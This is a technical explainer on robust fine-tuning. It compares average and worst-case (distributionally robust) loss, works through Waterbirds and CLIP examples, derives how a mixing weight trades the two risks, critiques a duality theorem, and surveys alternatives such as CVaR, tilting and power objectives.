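# Average and worst-case loss in robust fine-tuning, and the weight that balances them

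## Average risk, worst-case risk and what fine-tuning does to each

Fine-tuning takes a machine-learning model already trained on a large and varied collection of data, such as several hundred million captioned images from the web, and trains it further on a smaller labelled set to perform one particular task well. Robust fine-tuning also aims to keep the model working when the data encountered in use differ from that labelled set. One way to pursue both aims is to train on a weighted mix of the model's average loss and its loss in the worst case that the developer wants to guard against. Throughout, w is the weight on the worst-case loss, so w = 0 means ordinary training on the average loss and w = 1 means training on the worst-case loss alone.

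### What an average leaves out

A training algorithm needs a number for how wrong a prediction is, and that number is the loss. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A model that gives the correct class 95% has a loss of about 0.05 on that image; a model that gives it 5% has a loss of about 3. The mean loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk,

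$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing θ to make this mean as small as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning is ERM that starts from a pre-trained θ instead of a random one.

Every example counts equally in that sum, so a small set of examples has little effect on it. This matters a lot in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds and labelled each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background is a useful clue to the label even though it isn't part of the bird. Each combination of label and background forms a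 group, and the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Take a model that does badly on exactly those 56. (The group sizes are real; the losses are invented for the arithmetic.) Say its loss is 3.0 on the waterbirds on land and 0.05 on the other 4,739 images. The average is

$$\frac{4739 \times 0.05 + 56 \times 3.0}{4795} \approx 0.084,$$

which is also what a model would score if it gave the correct class about 92% on every single image. ERM has little reason to repair the fault, either. Halving the loss on waterbirds on land, to 1.5, would lower the average by about 0.018. Shaving the loss on everything else from 0.05 to 0.032 would lower it by the same amount, and the average does not register which of the two happened.

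Sagawa and colleagues saw the same thing in trained models when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM. With early stopping, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group. Training to convergence raised those figures to 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network fitted the training images in all four groups perfectly and failed only on new images, which makes the problem harder to fix through the training loss.

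### The worst case over which set?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the mean with the largest expected loss over a stated set of distributions. That set, written 𝒬, is the uncertainty set, and the quantity to minimise is the worst-case risk:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues let 𝒬 contain every possible mixture of the four groups. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A mixture consisting entirely of the worst group reaches that maximum, so the worst-case risk equals the highest group loss. In the example it is 3.0, compared with an average of 0.084.

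Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A low worst-group loss protects against one kind of shift, a change in the proportions of the groups. If the bird classifier is used on a farm where ducks walk about the fields, waterbirds on land might go from 1% of the images to half of them. The expected loss still stays at or below the worst-group loss, as long as the birds and fields look like those in the training groups. But a duck in snow or an ink drawing of a duck belongs to none of the four groups, and the worst-group loss puts no limit on the loss for such images. They come from a new domain, which is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera, one country or one style of drawing.

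*Dual Risk Minimization* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines the worst case over all domains that the task could have, including new ones. It describes group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst *training* domain, as a more empirical version of the same idea. The paper's definition seems closer to what people want from a robust model, but this worst case is impossible to compute because most of those domains have no data, so training uses a proxy. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over only three domains: familiar data, shifted data, and adversarial data, meaning images altered to fool the model.

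Two papers that both minimise "worst-case risk" can therefore have little in common. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad 𝒬, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can produce overly pessimistic models that are optimised for implausible cases.

### What the training minimises and where the test happens

The choice between average and worst-case risk is separate from the choice between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) testing. Average and worst-case risk are quantities that training can minimise. ID and OOD accuracy measure how the finished model performs on new data, either from the distribution that supplied the fine-tuning set or from a different one. A model can be tested on both kinds of data whether it was trained to minimise its average loss or its worst-group loss.

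The score then brings in averages and worst cases again. An OOD score can be a mean over images, or a mean over several test sets, or the accuracy on whichever part went worst. The datasets that recur in this literature differ on exactly this point:

- **ImageNet** has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its usual OOD score is the mean accuracy over five variant test sets, which the table further down describes.
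- **iWildCam** has photographs of animals from camera traps, and the OOD images come from cameras at other locations. The usual score is macro F1, which computes for each species a balance between false alarms and missed animals and then gives every species the same weight. Some papers use plain accuracy instead, among them *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023), and their numbers do not compare with the rest.
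- **FMoW** has satellite images in 62 categories of land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018, and the OOD score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
- **CivilComments** has online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The score is the accuracy on the worst of eight demographic groups, and *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) uses it to study shifts between subpopulations, as opposed to shifts to new domains.

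The last three belong to a benchmark collection that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *WILDS*.

The line between ID and OOD is not always clear. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) avoids both terms because the fine-tuning set is not "in-distribution" for a pre-trained model that was not trained on it. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts ImageNet-V2 as ID, although most papers treat it as OOD, and this choice changes the size of the best-known result in the field.

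### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training brings their outputs closer together for matching images and captions. This makes it a zero-shot model. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose encoding is closest to the image's. Full fine-tuning, as Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define it in *Finetune like you pretrain*, puts a linear classifier on top of the image encoder and updates both by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images, which is plain ERM (w = 0).

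Li and colleagues report what this does to CLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest of the three CLIP models they test. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ID accuracy from 68.3% to 81.4% and lowered mean OOD accuracy from 58.7% to 54.8%. The model gained 13 points on the data it trained for and lost about 4 on the same kinds of object under other conditions. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, give the breakdown by test set, with totals that differ from Li's by a tenth of a point:

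| Test set | What it contains | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (ID) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs, same classes | 61.9 | 71.2 | +9.3 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions, 200 classes | 77.7 | 66.1 | −11.6 |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, 200 classes | 50.0 | 37.8 | −12.2 |
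| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches, 1,000 classes | 48.3 | 46.1 | −2.2 |
| ObjectNet | objects with varied pose, background and viewpoint, 113 shared classes | 55.4 | 53.3 | −2.1 |
| Mean of the five OOD sets | | 58.7 | 54.9 | −3.8 |

The 4-point drop in mean accuracy also hides a 9-point gain on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like ImageNet. Counting ImageNet-V2 as ID, as *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* does, leaves four sets whose mean accuracy fell by 7 points.

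The training loss and the OOD score are both averages, so the drop does not by itself prove that a worst-case term would help. It does show that the average loss on ImageNet photographs does not reward a model for still recognising a painted dog. Suzuki and colleagues also report that mean zero-shot accuracy on ten other tasks, such as naming flowers and aircraft, fell from 66.0% to 35.7% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Chopra and colleagues link this kind of drop to how far the parameters move. Across the methods they compared on a smaller CLIP model, larger moves away from the pre-trained weights went with lower zero-shot accuracy (a correlation of −0.82), and plain fine-tuning was among the methods that moved the parameters furthest.

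The CLIP figures are for a model from 2021, and the two reports may well draw on the same runs, since Li and colleagues reused some baseline numbers from earlier papers and Suzuki and colleagues do not mark their fine-tuning row as a reproduction. Work from 2026 still finds the same pattern. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fine-tuned the same model with three random seeds and got 81.35% ID and 53.69% mean OOD, which is 5 points below the zero-shot figure above. (It lists no zero-shot result, so this comparison is across papers.) With the coarser ViT-B/32, it got 44.04% OOD, compared with 48.7% for the zero-shot model on the same five sets in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026). *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes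 a similar decline for two other pre-trained models, SigLIP and TIPS, in image retrieval rather than classification.

How much accuracy a model loses under shift depends on the fine-tuning recipe. Wortsman and colleagues found that more aggressive fine-tuning, for instance with a larger learning rate, raised accuracy on the target data but could lower it a lot under shift. Oh and colleagues report that for several methods the trade-off worsened as training went on. Two gentler recipes in the comparison by Li and colleagues show no drop from the zero-shot OOD accuracy of 58.7%. Training the linear classifier first and then the whole network gave 81.8% ID and 60.5% OOD. Fine-tuning with CLIP's original image-and-text loss, the method of Goyal and colleagues, gave 82.6% and 60.2%. Both recipes have w = 0, so a worst-case term has to do more than beat plain fine-tuning, because better ways of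 minimising the average already do that.

Fine-tuning can also raise OOD scores. Zero-shot CLIP classifies ImageNet's objects fairly well but does poorly on camera-trap and satellite images. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the ID score on iWildCam from 8.7 to 48.1 and the OOD score from 11.0 to 35.0. On FMoW, it raised ID accuracy from 20.4% to 68.5% and OOD accuracy from 18.7% to 39.2%. The gap between ID and OOD scores widened on both datasets, on FMoW from under 2 points to 29. Distribution shift doesn't explain all 29 points, because the ID figure is an average over all test images and the OOD figure is the accuracy in the worst region. Some unknown part of the gap would remain even if the satellite images of 2016 looked just like those of 2013.

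## Writing average and worst-case loss into one objective

The model with the lowest average loss is usually not the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a classifier that detects skis in photographs. A model trained on average loss makes mistakes when the skis are clearly visible but the background is misleading. Training only on worst-case loss produces a model that doesn't use the background, so it does badly when the skis are hard to see and the background would have been a good clue. A mixed objective is meant to balance the two losses, and there are three common ways to write one.

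### From a ceiling to a weight

Li and colleagues trace worst-case training to Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. J. L. Hodges and Erich Lehmann brought the average back in 1952. They proposed taking, among all the rules whose maximum risk stays under a chosen bound, the one with the lowest average risk. Carried over to fine-tuning, with R̂ for average risk and R_worst for worst-case risk as before, this is

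$$\min_\theta \hat R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) \le \alpha .$$

The ceiling α is easy to explain to a client ("no region's loss goes above 0.5"), but it's awkward to train with. If α is too low, no model satisfies it, and if α is too high, it does nothing and the result is plain ERM. The usual remedy is to drop the ceiling and charge a price λ for each unit of worst-case loss:

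$$\min_\theta \hat R(\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{worst}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Dividing by 1 + λ leaves the minimisers where they were and turns the price into a share:

$$\min_\theta (1-w)\hat R(\theta) + w R_{\text{worst}}(\theta), \qquad w = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \quad \lambda = \frac{w}{1-w} .$$

So λ = 0.25 is w = 0.2, λ = 1 is w = 0.5, and λ = 9 is w = 0.9. Pure worst-case training, w = 1, corresponds to letting λ grow without limit. The division does matter a little in practice. The gradients in the λ version are 1 + λ times larger, so with plain gradient descent a sweep over λ at a fixed learning rate also changes the step size. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, mostly cancel this.)

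Any model that minimises the weighted sum R̂ + λR_worst also minimises R̂ subject to some upper limit on R_worst. To see this, suppose θ* minimises the sum, and set the limit at R_worst(θ*). Any θ within the limit has R_worst(θ) ≤ R_worst(θ*), and since its sum can't be lower than that of θ*, it must have R̂(θ) ≥ R̂(θ*). So θ* also solves the constrained problem. The argument doesn't require convexity. The converse can fail, because a weight λ that produces the same model as a given limit may not exist, and this is the weak point in a theorem of Li and colleagues.

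### Two groups and one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter θ and data in two groups. The majority has a 0.9 share of the examples and loss θ², and the minority has a 0.1 share and loss (θ − 1)². The majority wants θ = 0 and the minority wants θ = 1. The average loss is

$$0.9\,\theta^2 + 0.1\,(\theta-1)^2 = (\theta - 0.1)^2 + 0.09 ,$$

so ERM gives θ = 0.1, where the average is 0.09 and the worst-group loss is 0.81. Below θ = 0.5 the minority has the higher loss, and above it the majority does. Pure worst-case training stops where the two meet, at θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 in both groups.

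For θ below 0.5, the mixed objective is (1 − w)[(θ − 0.1)² + 0.09] + w(1 − θ)². Setting its derivative to zero gives θ = 0.1 + 0.9w, which reaches 0.5 at w = 4/9. For larger w, θ stays at 0.5, because increasing θ further would raise both the average loss and the highest group loss. For w up to 4/9, the average loss is therefore 0.09 + 0.81w² and the worst-group loss is 0.81(1 − w)².

| w | λ | θ | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
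|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.8100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.0981 | 0.6561 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.1224 | 0.5184 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.1629 | 0.3969 |
| 4/9 to 1 | 0.8 and above | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

More than half of the range of the weight w gives the same model, so someone who tried only 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would conclude that the weight has no effect.

The ceiling version gives the same answers here. A ceiling of 0.5184 rules out every θ below 0.28. Of the remaining values, θ = 0.28 has the lowest average loss, which matches the row for w = 0.2. In that row λ = 0.25, so raising the ceiling by 0.01 would lower the average loss by about 0.0025.

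### The mixture as a worst case of its own

The weighted sum looks like a compromise between two philosophies, but it is also a pure worst-case problem over a smaller uncertainty set. Write P̂ for the training distribution. Suppose that a fraction w of the data may be replaced by data from any distribution Q in the uncertainty set 𝒬, while the rest stays as it was. The model then faces (1 − w)P̂ + wQ. An expected loss under a mixture is the mixture of the expected losses, so

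$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(1-w)\hat P + wQ}[\ell] = (1-w)\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell] + w\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb E_Q[\ell] .$$

The right-hand side is the mixed objective.

In the two-group example, replacing a fifth of the data with minority examples changes the shares from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.28. ERM on data with a minority share of s gives θ = s, so here it would give 0.28, the same value the mixture gives at w = 0.2. Replacing a fifth of the data with majority examples instead would reduce the minority share to 0.08. A weight of 0.2 therefore protects against any minority share between 8% and 28%. This range is more concrete than "20% robust", and a developer can compare it with the minority shares that might occur in deployment.

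Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, is the version in which the replaced fraction may be anything at all. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give its worst-case risk, with ε for the replaced fraction, as

$$(1-\varepsilon) \times \text{mean loss} + \varepsilon \times \text{supremum of the loss} .$$

The proof uses the algebra above and the fact that an unrestricted Q can put all its weight where the loss is highest. The supremum may be infinite, because cross-entropy grows without bound as the probability given to the correct class approaches zero. An objective that is infinite for every model can't rank them. Chen and colleagues restrict the contamination to a bounded "bulk" region and bound the contribution of the remaining tail separately. They learn the region from data so that it holds at least a share 1 − γ of the true distribution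 with confidence 1 − δ. With m points set aside for this step, the smallest γ they can certify is √(log(2/δ)/2m), or about 0.043 for 1,000 points at 95% confidence. A maximum over a handful of groups also avoids an infinite objective, as long as each group's mean loss is finite.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, study the general case, in which 𝒬 can be almost any uncertainty set. They call it trade-off robust optimisation and write θ for w. By their account, the mixture first appeared in Shehadeh and Tucker's 2022 work on disaster relief, where it gave less conservative plans than pure DRO and a better response after the disaster than plans based on the average. The algebra is the same in both lines of work, but Chen and colleagues point out that the weight has a different meaning in each. For them, ε is a contamination ratio,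 a claim about how much of the data could be corrupted, so its value can be wrong. In trade-off robust optimisation, the weight is a choice about how conservative to be and has no true value to match.

One would expect a larger w to mean protection against more distributions. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that this holds exactly when 𝒬 is star-shaped around P̂, which means that 𝒬 contains P̂ and, for each Q in it, every mixture of P̂ and Q. To see why, take weights w₁ < w₂ and write

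$$(1-w_1)\hat P + w_1 Q = (1-w_2)\hat P + w_2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{w_1}{w_2}\right)\hat P + \tfrac{w_1}{w_2}Q\right].$$

If 𝒬 is star-shaped, the distribution in square brackets is in 𝒬, so everything covered at w₁ is also covered at w₂. The set of all mixtures of the training groups is star-shaped, and so are the usual sets that contain every distribution within some distance of P̂.

A set with only one alternative domain fails, as when the "worst-case" term comes from one extra dataset. The mixture (1 − w)P̂ + wQ is then a single distribution that moves from one domain to the other as w rises, and a model trained at w = 0.5 has a guarantee for the half-and-half blend but for neither domain alone.

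For a fixed θ, the mixed objective is linear in w. Its minimum over θ is therefore concave in w, rising fastest at small w and then flattening. In the two-group example, the minimum value is (1 − w)(0.09 + 0.81w) up to w = 4/9. It rises from 0.09 to 0.25 over that range and is halfway there at w ≈ 0.13. It follows that, as Tsang and Shehadeh advise, the weight needed to move a given fraction of the way from the optimistic value to the pessimistic one is smaller than that fraction. This applies only to the mixed objective, since the average loss in the example is 0.09 + 0.81w², which is convex.

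A developer can't get the intermediate models by solving the two extreme problems and blending the answers. In the example, a blend with weight 0.2 on the worst-case solution gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, while minimizing the mixed objective with the same weight gives 0.28. The mixing weight therefore differs from the coefficient that Wortsman and colleagues use to interpolate between the parameters of a zero-shot model and those of a fine-tuned one.

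The minimum of the average training loss is, in expectation, lower than the best achievable true loss, because training fits chance features of the sample. Adding the worst-case term raises the estimate. Under mild assumptions, there is a weight at which the two errors cancel on average. With more assumptions, Tsang and Shehadeh show that this weight shrinks towards zero roughly as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. But that weight corrects only for sampling error. More photographs from the same cameras do not remove the shift to new cameras, so there is no reason for a weight chosen to handle distribution shift to shrink in the same way. Their experiments are on inventory control and portfolio choice, which are very different from fine-tuning a network.

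### What raising the weight does to the two risks

In the table above, each increase in w raised the average loss and lowered the worst-group loss, until both stopped changing. This pattern holds for any model and any loss, provided training finds exact minimisers.

Let θ₁ minimise the objective at weight w₁ and θ₂ at a larger weight w₂. Let a be the change in average risk from θ₁ to θ₂, and b the change in worst-case risk. Since θ₁ is optimal at w₁ and θ₂ at w₂,

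$$(1-w_1)\,a + w_1 b \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-w_2)\,a + w_2 b \le 0 .$$

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives (w₂ − w₁)(b − a) ≤ 0, so b ≤ a. If the average risk fell (a < 0), b would also be negative and the first inequality would fail, so a ≥ 0. If the worst-case risk rose (b > 0), a would also be positive and the second inequality would fail, so b ≤ 0. Raising the weight therefore never lowers the average risk or raises the worst-case risk.

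How much average risk does a small weight cost? Often very little, and the reason is ordinary calculus. At the ERM solution the gradient of the average risk is zero, so a small step away from it costs an amount proportional to the *square* of the step. The worst-case risk generally has a non-zero gradient there, so the same step brings a gain proportional to the step itself. Write g for the gradient of the worst-case risk at the ERM solution and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the average risk. If H is invertible and the worst-case risk is smooth near that point, then for small w

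$$\theta(w) \approx \theta(0) - wH^{-1}g, \qquad \text{rise in average} \approx \tfrac12 w^2\, g^\top H^{-1} g, \qquad \text{fall in worst case} \approx w\, g^\top H^{-1} g .$$

In the two-group example, g = −1.8 and H = 2, so the average loss rises by 0.81w² and the worst-group loss falls by about 1.62w. At w = 0.05, the average rises by 0.002 and the worst-group loss falls by 0.079, about 39 times as much. At w = 0.4, the ratio is only 4. A developer who has no idea what weight to use therefore has a fair reason to try small ones first.

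The argument depends on the average being smooth at its minimum. With absolute losses, |θ| and |θ − 1|, in place of the squared ones and the same shares, the average rises with a slope of 0.8 between 0 and 1, so even a small step from θ = 0 raises it in proportion to the step. The worst-group loss falls with a slope of 1 up to θ = 0.5. The mixed objective therefore has slope 0.8(1 − w) − w over that range, which is positive until w = 4/9. The solution stays at θ = 0 for every weight below 4/9 and jumps to θ = 0.5 just above it.

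The gain can also be zero. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) lists two drawbacks of Wald's rule. The rule can overemphasize very improbable contexts, and it can focus on a context whose error rate is high whatever the parameters are, at the expense of contexts where training could help. If we add to the example a third group, too small to affect the average, whose labels are random and whose loss is stuck at 0.9, the worst-case risk becomes 0.9 for every θ from about 0.05 to 0.95. Its gradient at the ERM solution is zero, so every weight below 1 gives θ = 0.1, and at w = 1 all the values in that range tie. The worst-case term no longer helps the minority group it was meant to help. One noisy group is enough to cause this, so it's worth checking which group has the highest loss before interpreting a sweep over w.

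A large network can also bring g close to zero by fitting all of its training examples, as the ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues did on the Waterbirds training images. When every group's training loss is near zero, there is almost no trade-off left between average and worst-case training loss.

The monotonicity result applies only to the two risks in the objective, as measured on the training data. It doesn't cover accuracy on new images, where those networks still did badly in their worst group. A higher w could raise test accuracy in both the average and the worst group, or lower both, without contradicting the proof. Even on the training data, gradient descent on a network isn't guaranteed to find an exact minimiser. But if the training worst-case loss rises when w rises, the proof implies that either the optimiser failed to minimise the objective for at least one of the two values of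 w, or the logged worst-case loss isn't the quantity it was minimising.

### When no weight gives the model that a ceiling would

Suppose that only three models are available:

| Model | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Model B is a reasonable choice, and a developer who sets a ceiling of 0.6 on worst-case loss gets it, but no weight in the mixed objective selects it. The objective is 0.10 + 0.70w for A, 0.20 + 0.40w for B and 0.30 for C, so A is best below w = 2/7 and C is best above it. B is never the lowest because it lies above the straight line that joins A and C on a plot of the two losses, and weighted sums find only points on the plot's lower convex edge. When the losses are convex in the parameters, the whole trade-off curve is convex and weighted sums can find every point on it, but neural network losses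 are not guaranteed to be convex.

The three models are a counterexample to Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues' paper, which asserts strong duality for the ceiling problem in general. For any nonnegative weight λ, the minimum of R̂ + λR_worst, minus λα, is a lower bound on the average risk attainable under the ceiling α. Strong duality means that the best of these bounds equals the lowest attainable average risk. With α = 0.6, the lowest attainable average is 0.20, but the best bound, at λ = 0.4, is 0.18.

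The proof has three steps. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, because −log is a convex function: averaging two models' probabilities gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The maximum over domains of convex functions is also convex. Slater's condition, which asks for at least one model strictly under the ceiling, then gives strong duality. (The proof therefore needs α to be above the lowest attainable worst-case risk, a restriction that the statement of the theorem leaves out.)

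All three steps are correct if the minimisation runs over a convex set of *predictions*. But the theorem minimises over parameters θ, and the predictions that a fixed network can produce needn't form a convex set. Averaging the outputs of two fine-tuned networks means running both as an ensemble, and in general no single setting of the parameters reproduces the average.

Suppose again that the groups have shares 0.9 and 0.1, and that each of the three models gives the correct class the same probability on every example within a group. A gives it about 0.978 in the majority and 0.449 in the minority, and C gives it 0.741 in both. Averaging the probabilities from A and C yields 0.859 and 0.595, for an average loss of about 0.188 and a worst-group loss of about 0.519. This blend beats B on both losses. If such blends were always available, B wouldn't matter and the theorem would hold. Without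 them, B is the best model under the ceiling, but no λ selects it.

The conclusion still holds in one common case, for a different reason. If the image encoder is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained, cross-entropy is convex in the classifier's parameters, so every ceiling above the minimum has a matching weight in the combined objective. This argument does not apply to full fine-tuning. The set of predictions a very flexible network can make may be close to convex, but that would need a separate argument.

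This gap matters little for the paper's experiments, because Li and colleagues never solve the ceiling problem. They use a weighted sum from the start, with a chosen λ and a proxy for the worst-case risk. The theorem motivates the method, but the experimental results don't depend on it. The gap matters more to a developer who has a ceiling to meet. If the results of a sweep over λ fell into two clusters, with nothing in between however fine the grid, that would suggest the trade-off curve has a non-convex section, although unstable training could produce the same pattern.

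### Other ways to move between the average and the worst case

The mixing weight is only one of several controls with plain ERM at one end and the worst case at the other.

**The radius of the uncertainty set.** This objective is only the worst-case loss over a set of distributions around the training distribution, and the radius controls the size of the set. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, use this approach to learn step sizes for optimisation algorithms from sample problems. Their set contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They prove that the minimised objective never falls as the radius grows, and that it ranges from the empirical optimum to the optimum for the worst problem in the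 class.

In their setting, theory gives little help in choosing the radius, so they select it by cross-validation, as one would a weight. A bound on the radius needed to cover the true distribution could make a radius easier to justify than a weight, but the basic bound shrinks only as N^(−1/q), where N is the amount of data and q grows with the square of the number of algorithm steps. For ten steps q is 89, so halving the radius would take 2⁸⁹ times as much data.

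The effect of the radius also depends on the distance used to define the set. A Wasserstein set lets the inputs themselves move. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) show that for linear regression with a small radius ρ, the robust objective is the average squared error plus 2ρ times the size of the coefficients times the mean absolute error. This penalty shrinks the coefficients without regard to groups. A set defined by changes in group shares instead has the same effect as the mixing weight. In the two-group example, letting the minority share differ from 0.1 by up to r gives θ = 0.1 + r, the same path as before with r = 0.9w.

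Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the fraction β of examples with the highest loss. It equals the average loss at β = 1 and approaches the loss on the single worst example as β nears zero. Chen and colleagues show how CVaR relates to contamination. Huber's model adds a fraction of bad data, whereas CVaR is the highest mean loss that can result from deleting a fraction 1 − β of the data, which means removing the examples with the lowest losses. A set that allows any change of up to ε in total variation, the share of probability moved, permits both adding and deleting. Its worst-case risk is (1 − ε) times the mean loss over the worst 1 − ε of the data, plus ε times the supremum of the loss.

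To raise the minority from 10% to 28% of the data, contamination has to replace 20% of the examples, and CVaR has to delete 64%. Swapping majority examples directly for minority ones means changing 18% of the examples.

**Exponential tilting.** With group shares p_g and group losses ℓ_g, the objective is

$$\tau \log \sum_g p_g \exp(\ell_g/\tau) .$$

The objective approaches the average loss when the temperature τ is large and the highest group loss when τ is near zero. Hanselle and colleagues derive this objective from a worst case over group shares. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the shares close to their original values. In the gradient, each group's weight is proportional to p_g exp(ℓ_g/τ), so the emphasis shifts smoothly as losses change.

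**The power p.** Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, raise each group's mean squared error to the power p/2 and average the results. At p = 2 this is the ordinary average over groups, and as p grows, the worst group increasingly dominates. The intermediate objectives may also be easier to optimise than the worst case, which has no derivative at points where the worst group changes. With m groups, p = log₂ m brings the combined error within a factor of 2 of the maximum. This is a useful guide for a thousand groups, where p is about 10, but for the four groups of Waterbirds it gives p = 2, the plain average, so it doesn't help there. The average counts groups equally regardless of size, so p = 2 matches ERM only if the groups are equally large or the terms are weighted by group share.

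Once the power objective includes those shares, we can compare all five controls on the two-group example. The last column gives the setting of each control that reproduces θ = 0.28, the solution at w = 0.2.

| Control | Setting for the average | Setting for the worst case | Setting for θ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight w | 0 | 4/9 or more | 0.20 |
| Radius r on the minority share | 0 | 0.4 or more | 0.18 |
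| CVaR fraction β | 1 | 0.2 or less | 0.36 |
| Temperature τ | towards infinity | towards 0 | 0.35 |
| Power p | 2 | towards infinity | 3.3 |

With two groups and one parameter, the choice of control hardly matters, because all five trace the same path of solutions at different speeds. The weight, radius and CVaR fraction reach the worst-case solution at a finite setting, while tilting and powers only approach it.

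The weight, CVaR fraction, power and temperature also respond differently to changes in the loss. If every loss doubles, for instance because two identical terms are added together, the temperature has to double as well, but the other three can stay the same. If a constant is added to every loss, the temperature can stay the same, but a given power has a different effect. A weight or a CVaR fraction is therefore easier to reuse across projects, though neither has a universally good value.

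With three groups the paths separate. Take shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and current losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. These are the shares of the next gradient step that each group gets:

| Objective | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mixing weight, w = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| CVaR, β = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tilting, τ = 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

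The mixed objective puts all the extra weight on the worst group and slightly reduces the weight on the second worst, even though their losses are close, at 0.6 and 0.5. If training brings the worst group's loss below 0.5, the extra 20% shifts abruptly to the other group. CVaR and tilting increase the weight on both groups, which seems better when a dataset has many groups and several do badly. But the mixed objective's w is easier to interpret, because w = 0.2 always means that a fifth of the data may be replaced, however many groups there are.

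## Estimating the worst-case loss

The average term in the mixed objective is computed directly from the training losses. The worst-case term has to be estimated from those losses, and the effect of w depends heavily on the rule used to estimate it. At w = 0.2, one rule puts an extra fifth of the objective's weight on the 56 waterbirds on land, while another puts it on a single image that may be mislabeled.

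### The highest mean loss among labelled groups

If every training example has a group label, the natural estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i ,$$

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and ℓ_i is the loss on example i. As w rises, the worst group's share of the objective grows from p_g, its share of the data, to (1 − w)p_g + w. For waterbirds on land, w = 0.2 means going from 1.2% to 21%, so each of those images counts about 18 times as much as under ERM. The model is pushed to lower that group's loss until another group becomes the worst, and from then on to keep the two level.

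Small groups make the estimate noisy, and taking a maximum biases it upwards. Suppose four groups all have a true loss of 0.5 and each measured mean has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the four means will then average about 0.60, and with a hundred such groups it would average about 0.75. Minibatches add another problem, because a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images has no waterbird on land about 22% of the time. (Group DRO, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, keeps a running weight for each group instead of taking a fresh maximum in every batch.)

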